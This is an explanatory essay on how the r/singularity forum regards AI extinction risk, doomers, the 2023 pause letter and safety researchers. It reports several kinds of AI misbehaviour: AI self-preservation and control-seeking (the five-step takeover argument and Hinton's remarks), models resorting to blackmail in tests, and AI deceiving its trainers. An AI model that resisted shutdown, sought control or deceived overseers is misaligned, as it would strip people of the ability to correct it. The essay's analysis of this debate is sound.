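# How r/singularity regards AI risk, "doomers" and AI safety researchers

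## The forum and how its opinions can be known

r/singularity is a large discussion forum on Reddit about advanced artificial intelligence and what it may do to the world. A forum of this kind is a subreddit: it has one subject, volunteer moderators run it, and users vote its posts and comments up or down. The name comes from the technological singularity, a hypothetical time when AI surpasses human intelligence and changes civilization radically. Users post news about AI models, robots and companies, along with a great many jokes. They also argue about whether AI could drive humanity extinct, and about whether the people who warn of this deserve a hearing. Anyone can read that argument. Working out how many members hold which view is much harder, because few of them write anything and Reddit's voting system decides which of those few a visitor sees.

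### Age, size and self-description

The forum was created in January 2008. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025), a study of 39 AI-related forums, gives the date as 28 January. *The Singularity*, an entry in the internet culture encyclopedia Know Your Meme, gives it as 29 January. A difference in time zones could explain the gap.

r/singularity stayed small for a long time. According to *About r/singularity*, a page in The Hive Index's directory of online communities, about 5,000 people joined in 2016 and 42,000 in 2021, then 1.6 million in 2023 and 1.8 million in 2024. Growth slowed to 342,000 in 2025 and 223,000 in the first eleven months of 2026, which brought the total to roughly 4.0 million in November 2026. If those figures are right, around 85% of the members joined in the two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022.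 A change in the forum's mood since then may therefore reflect the different views of newcomers rather than anyone changing their mind.

The 4.0 million comes from a third party because Reddit stopped showing member counts in September 2025, as Tubefilter (2025) reported. Two older figures fit it reasonably well. A copy of the forum's front page from spring 2024 has 2,264,966 subscribers, and a tool for finding similar forums, Notifier's *Subreddits Similar To*, had 3,809,357 in about January 2026. Add the directory's intake for 2026 to that second number and the result is 4.03 million. (All three probably go back to Reddit's own counter, so this is a check on the copying more than on the count.)

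A member is anyone with an account who once pressed the join button, even if they never came back. Reddit said it dropped the member count because the number often reflected a forum's age rather than its current activity. The company now shows how many different people visited in a week, averaged over 28 days, and how many posts and comments went up in the past seven days and stayed up.

In spring 2024, the moderators wrote on the front page that the forum was committed to "intelligent understanding" of the singularity. They said the community studies the creation of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work), predicts that it will arrive in the near future, and holds that "deliberate action ought to be taken to ensure that the Singularity benefits humanity."

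Both enthusiasts and worriers can agree with that statement. Enthusiasts expect a great benefit soon and take "deliberate action" to mean building AI, while worriers read the phrase as an admission that the benefit will not come by itself. The wording leaves open whether the action should speed AI up or slow it down. By contrast, the moderators of r/ControlProblem, a forum about keeping advanced AI beneficial, name human extinction as a possible default outcome in their description.

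The ambiguity predates the forum, because the sentence closely follows the usual definition of singularitarianism, a movement whose adherents believe that superintelligence is likely and that people should steer it toward good ends. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a set of principles for the movement in 2000 and co-founded an institute to hasten the singularity. Within eight months he had begun to worry that a highly intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent. His institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has since concluded that further AI development leads to human extinction by default. Some of the best-known pessimism about AI therefore grew out of the same hopes that the forum's description expresses.

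Two pieces on the wider AI debate describe beliefs that optimists and doomers share. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council describes both groups as expecting the singularity, though optimists foresee abundance and doomers foresee harm. *ai as a psychosocial singularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that doomers and accelerationists share a worldview in which AI is advancing at incredible speed and the human chapter of history is closing. If that is right, a member of r/singularity who joined out of excitement already accepts much of what the pessimists' argument requires. The member and the pessimists would still disagree about whether the outcome will be good and whether anyone can influence it.

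### Doomers, decels and accelerationists

"Doomer" is a usually dismissive label for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. An accelerationist wants advanced AI developed as fast as possible. In *AI Doomer Doublethink*, the blogger internetofbugs describes accelerationists as a mix of true believers and people who stand to make money. Accelerationists use "decel", short for "decelerationist", as an insult for someone who wants AI slowed down. Notifier's list of forums resembling r/singularity includes a 125-member forum whose description begins "No decels or neutrals allowed."

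Words like "doomer" circulate far beyond Reddit, and prominent people use them with some contempt. Clarke's *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen on a residency for people who make videos about the dangers of AI. Andreessen called the inner circle of "AI doomerism" a "lifestyle grift" and said its young followers believed propaganda. A forum user who types "doomer" may be expressing the same contempt or just using the shortest word available.

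Two other terms come up constantly. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. p(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The number is less exact than it looks, because one person may have the next ten years in mind and another the next thousand, and because some estimates are conditional on somebody building superintelligence and others are not.

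The word "doomer" lumps together people who disagree with each other. Some are nearly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone, and they are doomers by any definition. Others have a p(doom) of 10%, so they think catastrophe is unlikely, but they may consider a one-in-ten chance of extinction intolerable and often get the same label. A third group doesn't think about extinction, but expects AI to take their jobs, enrich a handful of owners and make public life worse. A reader who counts uses of "doomer" in a thread, or hostile replies to "doomers", can't tell from the word alone which group a commenter means.

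A person's p(doom) also doesn't determine what they want done. One user may put the risk at 50% and still oppose a pause, a halt to training AI systems above some level of capability, because they expect other countries to carry on, while another may put it at zero and want AI slowed to protect jobs. A comment mocking the open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause, therefore doesn't necessarily show whether the commenter thinks AI could kill us all.

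### How a comment becomes visible

Before a member of r/singularity can dismiss a researcher's warning in the press that AI could end humanity as doomer talk, somebody has to post the story, usually under a headline that sets the tone for the replies. The people who post are not a fixed group of regulars, to judge by r/ChatGPT, a neighbouring forum. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that the median poster there had posted only once. First-time posters accounted for about half of each day's posts, and the number of posts did not rise with the number of subscribers.

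Most visitors write nothing. Even a very big thread, with 2,000 different commenters, would include only one member in 2,000.

The best close study of how people vote on Reddit is a decade old and covers the site as a whole. For *Consumers and Curators* (2017), Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger used a browser extension to record every click, page load and vote by 309 registered users for a year. About half of these users voted in fewer than 1% of their interactions. Participants voted on 41,540 posts, 73% of them without first opening the content or the comments. They were volunteers recruited through posts on Reddit, so they were if anything more engaged than the average visitor. Even so, *Predicting User-Interactions on Reddit* (2017), which also had 309 respondents, kept only 186 after discarding everyone who had opened or voted on fewer than ten posts.

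So people who voted on the extinction story were quite likely voting on its headline. People who vote on a comment have presumably read it, but not necessarily the article under discussion.

Reddit uses votes to rank posts, and the ranking affects which ones get read. Glenski and colleagues found that users were about four times as likely to interact with the top post in a list as with the tenth, and that they changed the default sorting on only 3% of page loads. More attention brings a post more votes, which keep it near the top. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) tested the effect of a single vote by giving Reddit posts one upvote or one downvote at random. The upvote raised the average final score and the downvote lowered it, although the downvote did not reduce a post's chance of reaching the very highest scores. Because the votes were assigned at random, the quality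 of the posts can't explain the difference.

Comments work in a broadly similar way, with replies nested under the remark they answer. Suppose the doomer jibe goes up ten minutes after the story and ends with a score of 400, while a careful reply about alignment arrives six hours later and ends with 12. The gap may partly reflect what members believe, but it also reflects timing, because most readers had left before the careful reply appeared. The score is also upvotes minus downvotes, so a badly split forum with 1,000 votes in favour and 600 against would show the same 400 as one with 400 in favour and none against.

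An upvote doesn't necessarily mean agreement either. People also upvote posts that amuse them, and many posts on r/singularity are meant to be funny. The Hive Index lists 67 recent posts under the forum's five most common labels, and 20 of them were labelled "Meme" or "Shitposting" (deliberately silly posting). A joke about killer robots may get upvotes both from people who find the idea ridiculous and from people who fear it.

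Moderators also affect which opinions readers see. They can remove posts and comments and ban users, and most readers never learn what was removed. In 2024 r/singularity's rules asked for on-topic posts and respectful behaviour and barred self-promotion, so a moderator has to decide whether "doomer" is disrespectful. Moderators elsewhere have gone further. Zorz (2026) reported in *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* that the volunteer moderators of a software forum had barred AI projects altogether. On r/accelerate, a pro-AI forum, a moderator announced that the team had quietly banned more than 100 users with delusions about AI, according to 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions*.

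*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) collected 849,603 posts from 20 forums about AI products and found that moderators had removed, or users had deleted, about 181,000 of them, more than one in five. The share may differ on r/singularity, but anyone reading an old thread there should assume that some of it is missing.

### Threads, counts and outsiders' descriptions

There are three kinds of evidence about the forum's opinions, and a single thread is the most direct. It records people's arguments in their own words, along with the objections to them, and can show that a view existed on the forum and drew approval on a given day. It can't show what share of members held that view, because the headline affects who takes part. A thread about a pause proposal, for example, will mostly attract people who already care about pauses.

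Automated counts can cover a great many posts because software does the labelling. Pessianzadeh and colleagues started with 1,944,899 posts from their 39 forums, including r/singularity. They kept posts that mentioned generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) and dropped those with no body text, which would exclude a bare link or a picture with a caption. This left about 230,000 posts. Five crowd workers labelled each post in a sample as expressing trust, distrust, both or neither, and agreed with one another 77% of the time on average. A language model then labelled the full set, classifying 31% of posts as trust, 26% as distrust, 41% as neither and 1% as both.

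The model was good at recognising plain trust and plain distrust but poor at recognising mixed feelings, catching only 15% of the posts that people had marked as "both". The study's error analysis links this to ambivalence and irony, and irony is common on r/singularity, where users joke a lot.

A more serious obstacle for anyone interested in extinction is that much of the "distrust" in this study is annoyance with a product. In one example, a user complains that GPT-4 has become slow and keeps failing with an error. The model detected unreliability in 56,257 posts and malevolence, the belief that AI has harmful intent, in 10,303. The study counts competence as a form of trust, but fear of superintelligence depends on believing that AI will be extremely competent, so a terrified user could be classified as trusting. The study also pools its forums, and the busiest, r/ChatGPT and r/OpenAI,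 can outweigh the rest.

Counts like these are better at detecting change, because a tool that makes the same mistakes every month can still show a real difference between months, as long as the mix of posts stays roughly the same. Cruder tallies are of little use even for that. The Hive Index lists "Hate", "Tired" and "Worst" among r/singularity's most popular topics, which looks like the result of software counting words without regard to context.

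The remaining kind of source is descriptions by outsiders. Some are a single line. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) introduces r/singularity as a technology-focused forum that also discusses speculative questions about existential transformation. A longer description, The Lurk Report's newsletter article *The Singularity Is Becoming a Deployment Problem*, summarizes a month of threads from about May 2026. It describes users arguing over who would own the wealth that AI produces, and over whether a money-handling bot that somebody had tricked was "funny or terrifying." A good description catches irony and recurring worries that software misses. But it also depends on which threads the writer opened and what story the writer wanted to tell, and the Lurk Report article says that the pattern was "cleaner than the feed."

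## The dispute over extinction risk, a pause and the people who warn

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that month. The signatories wanted labs to use the pause to write shared safety rules and have outside experts check compliance. The Guardian (2023) reported that more than 30,000 people had signed by September, but the labs had not paused. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told the paper he had never expected the letter to stop the labs, and blamed a "race to the bottom" among companies.

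Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. In TIME on 29 March, he wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but that the letter was "asking for too little to solve it." He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He called on governments to shut down large clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. He also wanted them to be willing to bomb a rogue data centre, even at some risk of war. He argued that people normally learn from failed attempts, but nobody would survive a failed attempt at controlling a superintelligence.

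The computer scientist Scott Aaronson disagrees with Yudkowsky but found his position more coherent than the letter's. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, Aaronson pointed out that Yudkowsky's camp can explain when training could safely resume, namely once people understand their AIs well enough to show mathematically why they won't do anything bad. Aaronson said the signatories' position left him "deeply confused."

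A member of r/singularity answered the letter with a post titled *My case against the “Pause Giant AI Experiments” open letter*. In the comments, one user urged people to prioritize the lives AI could save. Another called this facile, because nobody knows how many deaths the technology might cause. The first user replied that we already know an unusual amount about both the risks and the benefits. They thought the very good outcomes required little more than avoiding a few bottlenecks, which humanity had arguably already passed, while Yudkowsky's case depended on a series of assumptions that past examples did not support.

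The worried user then posted a long plea, in the voice of a language model, for its own "complete eradication." The plea may have been machine-written or a joke, and the only reply joked about the poster's username. The archived copy of the exchange has no scores, so it's unclear which view readers preferred.

An earlier r/singularity thread contains a fuller case for concern, and it does have scores. It probably dates from late February 2023, since the poster mentions the podcast Bankless, on which Yudkowsky had just appeared. The poster, a former accelerationist, had thought that alignment people "just didn't get it." They had seen others call Yudkowsky a doomer and had dismissed him too, "with no rationale for doing so." Later they noticed they had never seen a real refutation of his argument and asked the forum for one.

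Several people tried, but others were tired of the subject. A comment reading "another of these huh" got 7 points, and one asking what the post added to dozens of others from the past couple of days got 10. The poster admitted that it added nothing new, but said accelerationists had spread their own mood by posting the same things over and over. The post finished on 11 points and the top reply on 12, so a few voters could have reversed the order.

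### What a delay would cost

The best argument against a pause is that, if advanced AI would cure diseases, some patients alive now will die during a delay who would otherwise have lived. Outside the forum, Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who runs an AI company, made a related complaint in *Don't Shut Down AI Development* (2023) that the letter's backers were biased towards AI's risks and neglected its benefits. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* objected that the letter contained rhetorical questions instead of an analysis of trade-offs.

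Nobody in the r/singularity exchange attempted that analysis either, but a rough version is easy. About 60 million people die each year. If we assume, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths from the day it arrived, and that a six-month pause would delay its arrival by six months, the pause would lead to 15 million additional deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so the pause would be worth it if it lowered the probability of extinction by about 0.2 percentage points.

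Yudkowsky's shutdown would lose far more lives, because he thought that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take 30 years or more. On the same assumptions, a 30-year delay would lose 900 million lives, so the shutdown would have to lower the risk by about 11 percentage points to be worth it. Somebody with a p(doom) of 5% could therefore consistently support the letter and oppose the shutdown. Fewer lives would be lost if governments adopted an exception that Yudkowsky said he might allow, for AI trained only on problems in biology. Counting future generations would greatly strengthen the case for delay.

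The worried commenter was right that this calculation needs a number nobody has. But not having it is also a problem for supporters of a pause, who don't know how many lives it would save. Their best answer is that people can end a pause that has gone on too long, but can't reverse extinction. For someone with a terminal illness, though, the delay is irreversible too. The disagreement about how much we already know therefore matters a great deal, because waiting is hard to justify if the risk is well understood and small.

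A few users don't seem to think extinction would be much of a loss. In the February thread, a comment that humanity "had a good run" and that AI might be better for the planet got 8 points, though it may have been a joke. Another user wrote that dominant species are always replaced and that they didn't care, and that comment scored minus one. The poster had expected some of this. They described one kind of accelerationist as shouting "Ride or die! Utopia or eternal torture!" and said such a person was almost impossible to reason with. But they said they blamed no one for a view they had held for years.

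### Whether a pause could work

Many people who took the danger seriously still thought a pause was hopeless. Fortune (2023) quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, as saying "the research will happen in China if it doesn't happen here." Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called it a collective action problem, in which each developer might prefer that everybody stop but none wants to stop alone. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, said the proposal was "not plausibly implementable." Even Elon Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, later said he hadn't thought anyone would agree to it.

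The Center for Data Innovation warned that a pause would let China gain an advantage, according to ITIF's *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is ‘Dangerous’* (2023). A similar worry applied to competition among US companies. OpenAI was ahead in early 2023, so a halt at the level of GPT-4 would have set it back the most and given its rivals six months to catch up. That could have made the race closer and put each company under more pressure to cut corners.

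Yudkowsky's answer to the China objection was to make the halt worldwide and make clear to China that the United States was not seeking an advantage. Hinton, though pessimistic, gave a reason this might work. Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, reports him saying that everyone is "in the same boat" on the existential threat and so ought to be able to cooperate. An AI takeover would be as bad for Beijing as for Washington. But this argument only persuades a government that believes in the threat, and Hinton himself thought it naive to expect a stop while companies and countries compete.

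The China objection is a good argument against a voluntary pause by American companies, which is roughly what the letter would have produced. It is weaker against a treaty with inspections, because the purpose of a treaty is to stop other countries from carrying on, though a treaty is also much harder to get.

Technical progress makes enforcement harder still. A commenter in the February thread expected that by the time anyone invented AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work a person can), it would probably run on a home computer or a network of them, and that somebody "evil or reckless enough" would run it without safeguards. Yudkowsky's falling cap on computing power is meant to deal with this. But if algorithms kept improving for decades, the cap would eventually have to cover ordinary people's computers, which are far harder for inspectors to find than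 data centres. A pause would also give developers a strong reason to improve smaller models, since they could not train bigger ones.

Some people wanted to change how AI develops rather than stop it. The pro-progress commenter in the March exchange asked whether investing in the field was really more dangerous than leaving it to the "current corporate piecemeal situation", and Goertzel's title goes on to urge people to open AI up. By August 2026 there was also an open letter for another proposal, "pacing". In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing a pause to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine onto it. According to Mowshowitz, most of the letter's signatories want better chatbots, doctors and science as much as their opponents do, and object only to an extremely fast jump to superintelligence. A forum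 user who rejects a pause could agree with that position, though somebody would still have to check that no lab or country was secretly racing ahead.

### Arguing about something that has never happened

All of this matters much less if the extinction argument is wrong. The former accelerationist on r/singularity set it out in five steps:

1. An AGI will want to accomplish something.
2. It must continue to exist in order to accomplish anything.
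3. It will therefore have a drive to preserve itself.
4. Humanity is the only real threat to its existence.
5. It will therefore disempower or kill humanity.

The reasoning depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate aims. Being switched off would usually stop an AI from achieving its goal, whatever that goal is. Hinton made a similar argument in May 2023 but emphasised control more than survival. According to Brown, Hinton expected that AI systems able to set their own subgoals would quickly settle on gaining control, because more control makes almost any other aim easier to reach.

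In the thread's top-scoring reply, a commenter wrote that no leading model could remain active without input, which left "a very large safety gap for now," but allowed for a breakthrough. The objection is weaker today because developers run models inside programs that feed each output back in as part of the next input, so a model can work for hours and use tools without a person prompting every step.

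A user who went through the argument step by step raised a more lasting objection. They wrote that an AI wants something only if we tell it to, and that it could always report that a task can't be done. A second user replied that people will certainly give an AGI tasks, since that is what it is for, and that it must keep existing to complete any of them. The first user answered that an employee given an impossible assignment doesn't destroy mankind to complete it, but goes back and explains that it would be much harder than expected or would mean breaking the law. The second user said that employees act this way because humans care about humanity, and that there was no reason to believe an AGI would.

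The objector's best reply was that restraint comes from limits on effort and power as well as from caring about people. An AI that makes a reasonable attempt and then stops has little reason to fight anyone over the off switch. The five steps therefore have to assume that the AI will pursue its goal more or less without limit, which the poster didn't argue for. They also require the AI to be capable of winning such a fight. However, "reasonable effort" is hard to specify for a machine, even though it is easy to ask of an employee, and companies have an incentive to sell AI that doesn't give up easily.

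Other users thought the argument projected human nature onto machines. One wrote that killing for self-preservation is what we would do in the AI's place, and that an AI might equally treat us like beloved pets. Another remembered a three-year-old daughter skipping down a wet road to avoid hurting the worms, and couldn't see how a superintelligence would fail to understand what she had understood. But the daughter also cared about the worms, and the worry about AI is mostly that it might understand that it was hurting people and not care. When one user suggested simply programming AGI not to harm humans, another replied that nobody knows how to do it reliably.

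The original poster also doubted that an AI would be mildly well disposed towards us, and perhaps fly off into space and leave the Earth alone. The poster argued that giving an AI a little care for humanity is probably about as hard as giving it a lot, and suggested that people might never find out whether they had succeeded, because AI could bring years of great prosperity before it released an engineered pathogen.

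Sceptics find this sort of claim maddening because years of good behaviour would not count against it. The fullest statement of their complaint comes from outside the forum. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, and argued that it relied on parables and offered almost no evidence about real AI systems. They wanted a theory that made testable predictions about earlier and weaker systems, not a murderous superintelligence as proof, and said that Yudkowsky and Soares had explained events only after they happened.

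Yudkowsky and Soares do list real incidents, including models that resorted to blackmail in tests and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues replied that these behaviours are recognisably human, while the book predicts alien motives. This is a fair criticism of the book's theory, but it isn't very reassuring, because an AI's motives don't have to be alien to be dangerous. A commenter on the essay pointed out that a human who became superintelligent could also be a disaster.

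The two sides also disagree about how training works. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to evolution, which selected humans for having offspring but produced humans who love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution could act only through the genome, while training directly adjusts all the connections in a network. They think a child's upbringing is a better comparison. Children raised where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very probably come to think so too.

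Their most important disagreement is over whether we get more than one try. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that engineers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, and that those methods must then work the first time on an AI that is strong enough. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in between, when AIs will be like Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They say people can notice problems and fix them during this period, and that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because people did this.

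Gradual improvement works on faults that somebody can see. One commenter replied to the essay that if a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, that is reason enough to worry that a much more capable AI might do it, even if current models can't. They also complained that when researchers demonstrate such behaviour, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial. An argument from structure can be valid without a precedent. Engineers can reject a bridge design before any such bridge has collapsed because they have a well-tested theory of bridges, but there is no comparable theory for the motives of a superintelligence. The structural argument is therefore enough to make extinction a serious possibility, but it is much too loose to show that extinction is nearly certain.

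Aaronson takes a roughly similar position in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a review of the same book. He thinks current events now offer endless real examples for what used to be abstract arguments, but he is still much less confident of doom than Yudkowsky and Soares. In particular, he doesn't know whether an AI's goals will be independent of its abilities in the way that matters.

### Who is warning, and what they stand to gain

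In these two threads, critics of Yudkowsky attack his reasoning or complain that they have heard it before. One user remarked that Yudkowsky had been saying the same thing for a decade. Another wrote that "AI doomers just make up" the idea that a future AI would differ from a sensible employee and have the power to do as it liked. Nobody in either thread accused him of being motivated by money. That charge would be odd because he wants to close the whole industry down, although he does have a book to sell and a reputation at stake.

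Hinton is harder to dismiss as an outsider, because he shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on neural networks. He had long believed that computer models were less powerful than the brain. In May 2023 he announced that he was leaving Google, partly because he was 75 and partly because he had changed his mind about those models. He also said that Google had done nothing wrong. A company that wanted to advertise its products through fear would be unlikely to choose a departing employee who said that humanity might be "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence."

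Anthropic, an AI company that presents itself as especially concerned with safety, is more exposed to suspicion because it sells the technology it warns about. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that the rules favoured by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would entrench the company and weaken its competitors. When a powerful company shapes regulation to suit itself, this is usually called regulatory capture. A writer for The New Republic is just as suspicious but still wants strict regulation, and compares AI executives to those of fossil fuel companies. Someone who distrusts Anthropic's motives may therefore support or oppose regulating AI.

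Amodei answered some of these charges in August 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that, in a long post on X, he denied being responsible for the public's sense of doom about AI but acknowledged a problem of trust.

A search for r/singularity threads about Hinton's warnings or Anthropic's found none that could be opened, so the forum's reaction to them remains unknown. The closest evidence is a newsletter's description of the forum in spring 2026. The Lurk Report mentions "the usual distrust of AI CEOs" in a thread about OpenAI's Sam Altman and a universal basic income, and a joke thread in which Anthropic reaches 100% of global GDP within 21 months, but neither is about extinction. At least one commenter objected to dismissing experts, mocking other users in a thread about AI consciousness for thinking they knew better than a researcher with 14 years at Google DeepMind.

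People who oppose a pause also have financial interests. Pichai and Gomez run AI companies, and Google was one of the backers of the Center for Data Innovation. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, and they say the company's critics claim its work will destroy the world. On the other side, Emad Mostaque, who signed the letter, ran Stability AI, which might have benefited if OpenAI had paused for six months. Dismissing arguments because of financial interests would exclude most participants on both sides.

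The former accelerationist on r/singularity had no obvious product to sell. Their post opened by insisting they were neither a Luddite nor a doomer, and a commenter replied that this wasn't necessarily for them to decide.

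## How opinion has moved since 2023

The former accelerationist who asked r/singularity for a refutation in February 2023 had changed their mind. Showing that opinion across the forum has changed would require measuring it twice, years apart, in the same way, and nobody seems to have done that. The available evidence is one fairly good measurement from 2023, a few remarks by outsiders, and some figures on who has joined and who has gone elsewhere.

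### The first half of 2023

Qi, Pan and colleagues (2023) at the University of Rochester gathered 33,912 comments about AI from 388 subreddits for *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era*. They searched for words such as "ChatGPT", "OpenAI" and "LLM" in comments written between 30 November 2022 and 8 June 2023, a period that includes the open letter and Hinton's departure from Google. r/singularity supplied 6,797 of the comments, a fifth of the total and nearly three times as many as any other forum. These came from 2,674 people, or roughly one commenter for every 360 of the forum's more than 955,000 members at the time.

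The researchers had the model behind ChatGPT label each comment as positive, neutral or negative. Positive comments outnumbered negative ones on r/singularity, which is the study's only finding about the mood of that subreddit alone. Positive comments also outnumbered negative ones on r/ChatGPT and r/OpenAI, while r/technology and r/Futurology leaned negative. To check the labels, two of the researchers labelled 200 comments by hand. The model scored 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is good enough to detect a clear lean, but it could miss a slight lean or show one that doesn't exist.

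These labels, like the later counts of trust and distrust, don't reliably measure fear of extinction. One of the study's examples of a negative comment dismisses AI as "just another marketing buzzword" because GPT-4 doesn't understand what it is doing, and anyone who believes that has little reason to fear superintelligence.

The tone by topic is a little more informative, though it pools all 388 forums. Software sorted the comments into 232 topics, and the ten largest divided evenly:

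| Comments leaned positive | Comments leaned negative |
|---|---|
| AI in games and strategy | AI's consciousness and intelligence |
| Models and how to prompt them | OpenAI and the AI industry |
| Uses of GPT models | Training language models |
| AI's potential impact on society | Art and creativity |
| AGI and GPT models | Jobs and automation |

Consciousness and intelligence was the largest topic, with 1,488 comments, against 581 for jobs. Extinction is not among the ten topics listed. It may have been a smaller topic, since these ten account for only 29% of the discussion, or comments about it may have been grouped under AGI or society. As far as these labels show, Reddit users who wrote about AI during the months when the letter and Hinton were in the news wrote more about whether AI can think than about the risk of extinction.

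The study's best-known result is that technology forums were more divided than others. The University of Rochester's press office put the comparison between the tech community and the general public in its headline, *Who is more polarized about AI*. Jiebo Luo, the computer scientist who led the work, attributed the division to commenters' personal knowledge of the issues. He noted that famous technologists disagree too, with Hinton very pessimistic and Altman far more optimistic.

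The result is weaker than the headline suggests. It covers only the ten forums with the most comments, and the "general public" consists of r/Futurology, r/wallstreetbets (a stock-trading forum) and r/slatestarcodex, whose members follow a blog that often discusses AI risk. The analysis counted emotional words, and comments in the technology forums contained about one extra negative word per thousand and about one extra positive word per 1,800. This could equally mean that the forums had two angry camps, that everybody there wrote with a bit more feeling, or that individual users were both excited and afraid.

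r/singularity wrote 44% of the technology group's comments, so it probably influenced the result a good deal. It may not have been divided itself, however. A cheerful r/singularity pooled with a gloomy r/technology would raise both counts.

The thread *Reasonable sub for talking about the merits of AI x-risk arguments?* appeared on r/SneerClub, a forum for mocking Yudkowsky and his admirers. The archived copy is undated, but Reddit numbers threads in order, and this one's number suggests about May 2023. The poster asked where to discuss AI catastrophe without meeting Yudkowsky's followers. One person who disliked the whole subject recommended r/singularity and r/Futurology as "at least moderately skeptical of the AI doomerism", but added that both tended to believe the hype about AI and that the topic got a mixed response there. The same person thought r/ControlProblem accepted doomerism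 almost completely.

This is one person's impression, but the person's bias makes it more useful. Somebody on r/SneerClub is more likely than somebody who fears extinction to overestimate how many doomers a forum has, and this commenter still thought r/singularity leaned sceptical. The description also fits the two threads from early 2023, where Yudkowsky's critics and defenders both found a receptive audience.

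### Newcomers and breakaways

A year later, in spring 2024, the archived front page lists 22 posts submitted over about 21 hours, and none is recognisably about AI killing everyone. Two argue that AI trained on human writing could still become much smarter than people, which is a step in the pessimists' argument, but neither draws their conclusion. Others discuss whether to treat robots with moral respect, how AI might sort a lifetime of photographs, and whether "luddites" would stop being angry about AI art if artists received royalties. The darkest post imagines AI "driving" the bodies of lobotomized monkeys. The front page would look different on a day when a famous researcher resigned.

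Later, probably in early 2025, a commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many people take extinction risk seriously, wrote that r/singularity had become "much more safety-pilled compared to six months ago." The commenter welcomed the change and thought that even traditionally accelerationist communities were becoming less so as they looked at the facts.

This is the only explicit claim from someone who says they watched opinion shift, and it gives no examples. The writer was replying to a complaint that one AI safety campaigner's posts turned up everywhere. A few prolific campaigners can make a forum look more worried without persuading anyone, particularly if most visitors read only the posts near the top.

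Some enthusiasts were also unhappy with r/singularity. According to the Latin Times (2025), the founders of r/accelerate set it up as a pro-AI, pro-singularity alternative to "more skeptical tech forums" such as r/singularity and r/futurology. The newspaper doesn't give a founding date, but the forum was active by mid-2025.

The founders' own reasons are harder to establish. Notifier's directory, which leaves out forums' names, includes moderators' descriptions of two breakaway forums. One has 125 members and bars decels and neutrals. Its moderators describe it as an alternative to r/singularity and three other forums because those "became overpopulated", presumably with the people it bars. The other has 30,911 members and turns away "Luddites, Decels, & Anti-AIs", and its moderators describe its members as AI maximalists. The larger forum is more likely to be r/accelerate, which banned more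 than 100 people, because a forum with 125 members is unlikely to have banned that many.

Those bans brought r/accelerate, a forum founded to support AI, some press attention in 2025. They targeted users who believed, in the words of a moderator quoted by 404 Media, that they had "created a god or become a god" with a chatbot's help, and were unrelated to doomers. The moderator blamed the chatbots as well as the users, saying that today's language models reinforce unstable personalities.

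Users can easily be sceptical of both doom and AI, so the two outside descriptions don't establish that r/singularity moved from the first kind of scepticism in 2023 to the second in 2025. A user who thinks language models are overrated will find both Yudkowsky and the accelerationists ridiculous, and could have annoyed r/accelerate's founders without ever thinking about extinction. The existence of r/accelerate shows that some enthusiasts wanted a place with less argument, but not which argument they were tired of.

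### What people worried about in 2026

Early in 2026 an independent analyst searched all of Reddit for 40 phrases, including "AI safety", "AI alignment" and "AI replace jobs". The search returned 7,178 posts made between 29 January and 1 March, and 6,374 remained after the analyst removed irrelevant forums. Software grouped posts with similar wording, producing 23 groups that the analyst could interpret. The largest contained only about 10% of the posts.

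The most negative groups of posts were about losing jobs to AI, AI-generated spam, lost trust in particular AI labs, cheating and other misuse in schools, and artists being displaced. Posts about regulation, national AI progress and business adoption were close to neutral or slightly positive. The analyst concluded that Reddit users were most concerned about things they had experienced, and that these concerns were mostly not existential.

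That seems plausible, but the method makes that result more likely. A program that scores tone measures how upset the language is, and people who have just lost work to a machine write more angrily than people debating whether superintelligence would preserve itself. The five-step argument for extinction in the February 2023 thread, for example, is written quite calmly. A search for "AI replace jobs" is also bound to find unhappy people. The results cover Reddit as a whole, with no separate figure for r/singularity, where users might well differ from those on a forum for teachers or illustrators.

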